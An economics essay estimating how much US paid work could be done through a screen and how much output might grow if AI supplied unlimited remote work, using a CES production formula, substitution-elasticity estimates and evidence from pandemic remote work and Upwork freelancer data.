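Even if robots never learn to load a dishwasher reliably, AI could change the economy a great deal by taking over work people do on computers. How much depends partly on whether work with text and images as its inputs and outputs is a large share of all paid work (the share claim), and partly on what extra desk work is worth without extra nurses, cooks or builders to go with it.

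### Counting jobs, tasks and job adverts

The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Using the occupational database O*NET, Dingel and Neiman classified a US occupation as one that can't be done at home if it met any one of 15 conditions, such as most people in it working outdoors every day. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and, because they tend to pay well, 46% of wages.

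Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because they counted every job they couldn't clearly rule out. The figure includes nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers, and would be about six percentage points lower without them.

Epoch AI counted tasks instead of jobs. It had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in O*NET, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely, meaning with only a computer and an internet connection. Although that share is similar to Dingel and Neiman's estimate for jobs, only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote, and 18% had all of their top three.

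If remote tasks were spread at random across occupations, the chance that all five of an occupation's tasks were remote would be $0.34^5$, or about 0.5%. If every occupation were either wholly remote or wholly in person, 34% would have all five. The actual figure is in between, so more than half of remote tasks probably belong to jobs that also involve something important in person. Epoch explains the gap by saying that Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do from home in an emergency, when patients and pupils put up with worse service, while Epoch wanted to know which tasks AI agents might soon take over.

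*Who and how many can work from home?* relied on people recruited online to judge written descriptions of each occupation's tasks. It estimated that people could do 38% of Norwegian jobs from home, with a lower bound of 24% and an upper bound of 51%. Those bounds are a better guide to the uncertainty than the closeness of the 34%, 37% and 38% estimates.

Newer studies of AI start from the same 18,796 tasks in O*NET and reach very different totals. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) kept 10,131 of them, or 54%, mainly by having GPT-4o pick out the occupations that mostly involve computers and the tasks that someone can complete on one. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) used a stricter filter and kept 2,131, or 11%. Estimates also depend on the threshold for counting a whole occupation as digital. *GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, counts an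 occupation as digital if more than 60% of its tasks are, weighted by their importance, so a job could qualify with more than a third of its work away from the screen.

Measures of AI exposure are based on time saved. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a task is directly exposed if an AI agent with a browser and ordinary office software could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Tasks that are more than half physical, or that depend on meeting people in person, don't count. A task that falls from four hours to two is exposed, even though a person still spends two hours on it. The most lenient approach is to look for a single exposed task in each occupation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds at least one in 93% of 872 occupations, and in 64% of them it finds at least one that AI already carries out, judging by people's conversations with Claude.

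The share of job adverts that offer remote work is much lower. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify nearly 600 million adverts in five countries. By mid-2026, about 9 to 10% of US adverts offered at least one remote day a week, up from about 3.5% in 2019.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | US jobs that people could do entirely from home | 37% |
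| *Who and how many can work from home?* | Norwegian jobs that people could do from home | 38% |
| Epoch AI | US job tasks that people could do remotely | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose top five tasks are all remote | 13% |
| *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* | Tasks that someone can complete on a computer | 54% |
| *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | Computer tasks, with a stricter filter | 11% |
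| *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* | Occupations with at least one exposed task | 93% |
| Hansen and colleagues | US job adverts that offer remote work | 9–10% |

The advert figure is low partly because many employers let people work from home without advertising it. About a quarter of full US workdays took place at home or elsewhere away from the workplace in 2025. Employers also differ a lot in what they allow. In occupations that Dingel and Neiman consider suitable for home working, the share of adverts offering it averaged 16% and ranged from almost zero to 59%. Even firms in the same industry hiring for the same occupation made different choices.

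It is hard to say what a firm's decision to keep its accountants in the office means for AI. The firm may do so because they learn something useful there, which an AI system with only the files would miss, or because its managers prefer to see people at their desks.

### Remote work is not always text and images

A therapist who sees patients by video works entirely remotely, but she relies heavily on tone of voice and on how long patients hesitate before answering. Telephone sales and online teaching also depend on such cues. The share of work that uses only text and images as inputs is therefore smaller than the share people can do from home. Multimodal models can process speech, so relying on it doesn't rule out automating these jobs.

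A person working at home also uses what she learned elsewhere. A structural engineer with twenty years of site visits can review drawings from her kitchen, and every measure of remote work would count the review as a remote task. That label doesn't show whether the files contain enough to replace what she learned on those visits, which is a question for the record claim.

The measures can also leave out work that consists of text and images. Dingel and Neiman ruled out any occupation in which inspecting equipment or structures is very important, however much of the job is paperwork. Under their rules, 61% of architecture and engineering jobs could be done from home. When they used their own judgment instead, they put the share at 88%.

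An occupation also failed if working directly with the public was very important to it. Occupations that failed on only one condition account for 14% of US employment, and they most often failed on this one. Some of these public-facing jobs might become screen work if customers accepted it. A clerk who takes applications at a counter, for example, could get nearly everything she needs from a form. If every occupation that failed on only one condition became screen work, the total would rise from 37% to 51%.

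A reasonable guess is that people in the US could do about a third of paid work through a screen, and somewhat less with text and images alone. That is a large share, so the claim that much paid work could be done this way looks broadly right. But this is work that AI might be able to do, and the best AI system still produces acceptable work on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

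### What unlimited desk work would add

Epoch estimated what would happen if AI could do all remote work, using a standard formula for how an economy combines two kinds of labour:

$$Y = A\left[aR^{\rho} + (1-a)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

$Y$ is total output, $R$ is the amount of remote work, $N$ is the amount of all other work, and $A$ is overall productivity. The number $a$ is the weight of remote work, which Epoch sets at 0.34. The number $\rho$ determines how well one kind of work can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution:

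$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 and remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, employers use about 2% more of it relative to other work. If $\sigma$ is below 1, employers spend a smaller share of their money on remote work as it gets cheaper, because they don't use enough extra to offset the lower price. Epoch's example is farming. Machines made food much cheaper to produce, but people can only eat so much, and farming is now 1 to 2% of the US economy. By contrast, when powered looms made cloth cheap in the Industrial Revolution, people bought so much more that the industry grew.

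For a cautious case, Epoch takes $\sigma = 0.5$, so $\rho = -1$. If $A$, $R$ and $N$ all start at 1, the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.34/R + 0.66/N},$$

and output also starts at 1. As AI supplies more and more remote work, $0.34/R$ shrinks towards zero and output rises towards $1/0.66$, or about 1.5. More AI can't take it any further, because the other work hasn't grown.

But people who lose remote jobs can move to other work. If remote workers are 34% of the workforce and half of them move, the non-remote group grows from 66% to 83% of the original workforce. That makes $N$ about 1.26, and output rises to about 1.9 times its starting level.

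Epoch's optimistic case has $\sigma = 10$, and it expects output to grow more than tenfold. The formula gives these results if half of the displaced workers move:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output with 100 times as much remote work | With 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 130 |
| 4 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

The difference between an elasticity of 0.5 and 2 matters far more than the difference between 4 and 10. The elasticity also affects who gets paid. With 100 times as much remote work, remote work's share of income would fall from 34% to less than 1% in the cautious case and rise to about 96% in the optimistic one. Most of that income would go to the owners of the AI systems.

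An increase of this size would take billions of digital workers. Epoch estimates that ten billion of them working around the clock would need the computing power of about 250 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Doubling output over a decade requires growth of just over 7% a year, and a tenfold increase requires more than 25%. The tenfold increase is probable, according to Epoch's essay.

### Sending a third of workers home

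Epoch prefers a high elasticity because output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home. Millions of people also stopped working altogether, which may account for much of the fall.

The formula shows why this could be strong evidence. Suppose a third of the workforce had really switched from an in-person kind of work to a remote kind, raising the remote share of workers from 34% to 67%. Output would have fallen by 33% if the elasticity were 0.5, and by about 2% if it were 10. The actual fall was much closer to 2%. Epoch's fit to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9, although Epoch warns against taking the exact number seriously.

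But an accountant who starts working from home still does the same work. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day, while Dingel and Neiman's classification suggests that 37% of jobs could have been done there. So the US could send about a third of its workers home mostly by moving jobs that could already be done remotely. Nurses and warehouse workers kept going in. If this is what happened, $R$ and $N$ hardly changed, and the pandemic is very weak evidence about how well one can replace the other.

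Epoch mentions this alternative and argues that it leads to the same conclusion, because if more work can be done remotely, there is more for AI to automate. This argument supports a large increase in output, but not a tenfold one. If $a$ is 0.46, Dingel and Neiman's share of wages, and the elasticity is still 0.5, output rises about 2.6 times.

The output figures for 2020 may also hide a loss of quality. Epoch gives the example of doctors who saw patients by video, perhaps less effectively. Schools are an even clearer case, because national accounts value state schooling mostly by its cost, so a bad online lesson counts about as much as a good classroom lesson. But firms had only weeks to adapt in 2020. Over ten years they could find many more ways to replace in-person work, so the long-run elasticity may well be higher than any estimate from pandemic data.

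As its second piece of evidence, Epoch uses skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in for remote and other work. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be about 4 after allowing for a bias towards publishing low estimates. But the two distinctions don't match very well. Dingel and Neiman classify only 5% of jobs for health practitioners, such as doctors and nurses, as doable from home, compared with 65% of jobs in office and administrative support, much of which doesn't require a degree.

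The cautious elasticity of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, on the reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. Epoch calls this a pessimistic lower bound, but the true value could be lower. Before anyone changed jobs, unlimited remote work would multiply output by only 1.15 if the elasticity were 0.25, but by more than five if it were 0.8. People who agree that the elasticity is below 1 could therefore still disagree greatly about the result.

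### When a share of tasks becomes a share of output

In the formula, $a$ should be the share of income that goes to remote work before AI automates it. Epoch uses 34%, which is a share of the tasks on a list. A task that fills a teacher's whole morning counts the same as a form she fills in twice a year. If Epoch gave every task equal weight, the duties of a rare occupation would also count as much as those of a common one.

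The 34% figure may be too low, since Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people could do from home tend to pay well. But it could be too high if people spend most of their time on the in-person parts of their jobs. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) addresses the hours that each task takes, which the calculation leaves out.

The value of $a$ affects output less than the elasticity does, but it still matters. If the elasticity is 0.5 and half of the displaced workers move, output rises to about 1.2 times its current level when $a$ is 0.13, about 1.9 times when it is 0.34, and about 3.4 times when it is 0.54.

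The formula also counts only labour. Offices, machines, land and power stations contribute to output too, and AI can't multiply them by a hundred through desk work alone. If they earn 40% of income and don't grow at all, another standard formula reduces the cautious increase from 1.9 times to about 1.5, and the optimistic one from 31 times to about 8. In practice investors would build more of them. Epoch also argues that its estimates may be too low, because AI systems doing research would discover better methods and so raise $A$, which the calculation holds fixed. Both objections seem right, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

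### The report that waits for a visit

People who expect modest effects often argue that the slowest task limits output. Suppose a building inspector spends 34% of her time writing reports and 66% on visits, and every report needs a visit. If AI writes the reports instantly, she can spend all her time on visits and complete at most $1/0.66$, or about 1.5, times as many inspections. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it gives the same number as Epoch's cautious case before anyone changes jobs.

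The argument is convincing for a job that stays the same. But if visits become the only expensive part of an inspection, somebody will look for ways to make fewer visits. The owner could send photographs, and AI could use them to pick out the buildings that need a visit. Customers will probably also spend their time and money somewhat differently if software and design become almost free while haircuts don't. The large differences that Hansen and colleagues found between similar employers suggest that firms have more freedom over how they organise work than a list of tasks implies.

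There are limits to this, since extra inspection reports on the same house are of little use. Some bottlenecks also aren't physical. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a framework covering 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, warns against treating what AI can do as a forecast of who will lose their job. Customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need a person who is accountable. Lower costs can also increase demand so much that an occupation grows.

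When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the remaining work could be easier or harder than the old job. Anthropic (2026) looked at which tasks people already bring to Claude and what each occupation would have left without them. Travel agents would lose the complicated planning and keep selling tickets and collecting payments, which a website could do. Property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep negotiating contracts. They could then take on more buildings, and the time needed for negotiations would limit how many.

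Checking could also be the bottleneck. If people have to read everything an AI system produces, their reading time limits how much of its work they can use, even if every task is digital. So the formula's $R$ can't grow a hundredfold until AI's work is good enough that people can stop checking most of it.

### What businesses and workers report

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit from AI, about the same share as before.

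People use AI for many kinds of work but concentrate on a few. Anthropic's data from November 2025 covers more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations in the Claude app and 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the conversations and nearly half of the business traffic. In slightly more than half of the conversations, people worked with Claude, for example by revising a draft several times, and in 45% they handed the task over. These figures are a year old and come from a single company whose models are popular with programmers, so they probably understate how widely AI is used now.

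Perhaps about a third of tasks could be done remotely, but most of these still don't seem to involve much AI. AI may not be good enough at them, or firms may be slow to change. The adoption figures are consistent with either explanation, so people on both sides of the argument can cite them.

Few workers report losing a job to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed American adults, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6% said they had taken a job that AI created. But the poll covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and hadn't found another.

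### Upwork after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms should show the effects of automation early, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting work. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They gave each kind of work an exposure score, the share of its tasks that a language model alone could do in half the time or less. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

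After the release of ChatGPT, the number of contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7.0% compared with unexposed ones. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%. That is a surprisingly small effect for translation, which is almost entirely text work.

Siddiq and Zhang also studied which parts of a freelancer's profile mattered to clients. For each quarter, they built a model that predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win from four parts of the profile: self-description, credentials, reputation and price. They measured each part's importance by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging the change in the prediction. In the most exposed work, the first three together became about 7.8% less important after ChatGPT, and price became 1.1% more important. Some of the decline in the first three is automatic, because the four importance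 scores have to add up to predicted demand, and demand fell. Falling demand can't explain the rise for price.

Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to make freelancers' work more alike, which would leave less reason to pay extra for the best person. This fits the customer support study, in which AI helped novices much more than experts. Research from the Oxford Internet Institute found that demand moves away from experts for skills that AI can replace, but may move towards them for skills that AI complements.

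Other counts show much larger falls. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, Upwork's managers said early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The article also cites the data firm Vollna, which found that postings fell in 11 of 12 kinds of work, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%.

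These numbers don't contradict the 7%, because Siddiq and Zhang measured only the difference between exposed and unexposed work, which leaves out any decline that affects all freelancers equally. Their data also didn't include people who had closed their accounts, who may have been hit hardest. But Vollna's numbers don't follow exposure very closely. Translation is the most exposed work on the platform, yet it fell by less than IT and networking, so something other than AI probably contributed to the declines.

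At the same time, clients are asking for larger projects that involve AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that these projects have larger budgets and new combinations of skills. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings for the same kind of work in the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work also involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So freelancers seem to be getting bigger projects without much better pay for their time. AI may not be the reason the projects are larger, since clients with big projects may just be more likely to mention it.

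Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while the average income from each fell by 13%, which implies that total income from them rose by about 65%. If that pattern held across all remote work, remote work would look more like cloth than farming. But these figures cover only a small and fashionable part of the market, and some of the clients probably moved their money from other freelancers.

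Clients may be doing simple jobs themselves with AI and hiring people for the rest, which would explain why small contracts declined while large ones grew. But on the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on projects that take people longer. Clients may therefore prefer people for large projects because someone has to ask questions and take responsibility, rather than because the individual tasks are harder.

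### What would narrow the range

To improve on the 34%, researchers could ask a few thousand people in common occupations to keep a diary of their tasks for two weeks, recording the hours and marking anything they learned away from the screen. Multiplying the hours by wages would give the share of income for the formula. To check the diaries, researchers could give a second person in the same occupation only the files and messages from some of the tasks and see whether that person could finish the tasks.

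The elasticity is harder to measure, but the formula suggests how to do it. If $p_R$ and $p_N$ are the prices of remote and other work, then

$$\sigma = -\frac{\text{change in } \ln(R/N)}{\text{change in } \ln(p_R/p_N)}.$$

Suppose AI cuts the price of remote work to a tenth while the price and amount of other work stay the same. The elasticity is about 0.5 if employers then use three times as much remote work, and about 1.5 if they use thirty times as much.

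The calculation has to include work that AI does, but Upwork has no record of clients who translate something with ChatGPT. AI companies have some of the missing data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced a data release covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. To use it in the calculation, researchers would also need to know how much finished work those conversations produced and what that work would have cost before.

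A fall in what clients pay human translators wouldn't establish the elasticity either, because it would mainly reflect AI replacing people within remote work. The formula depends on whether more remote work can reduce the need for in-person work, so the best place to test it is an organisation that needs both. For a year or two, a chain of clinics could give AI agents all the paperwork in a randomly chosen half of its branches and change nothing in the rest.

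If nurses had been spending 34% of their time on paperwork, the clinics with agents should be able to treat about 1.5 times as many patients per nurse just from the time saved. If the clinics treated many more than that with equally good results, they would have found ways to replace some nursing with desk work, such as checking on patients by message instead of having them come in. If they treated hardly any more, something else would be limiting them, such as the number of rooms or the number of people who are ill.
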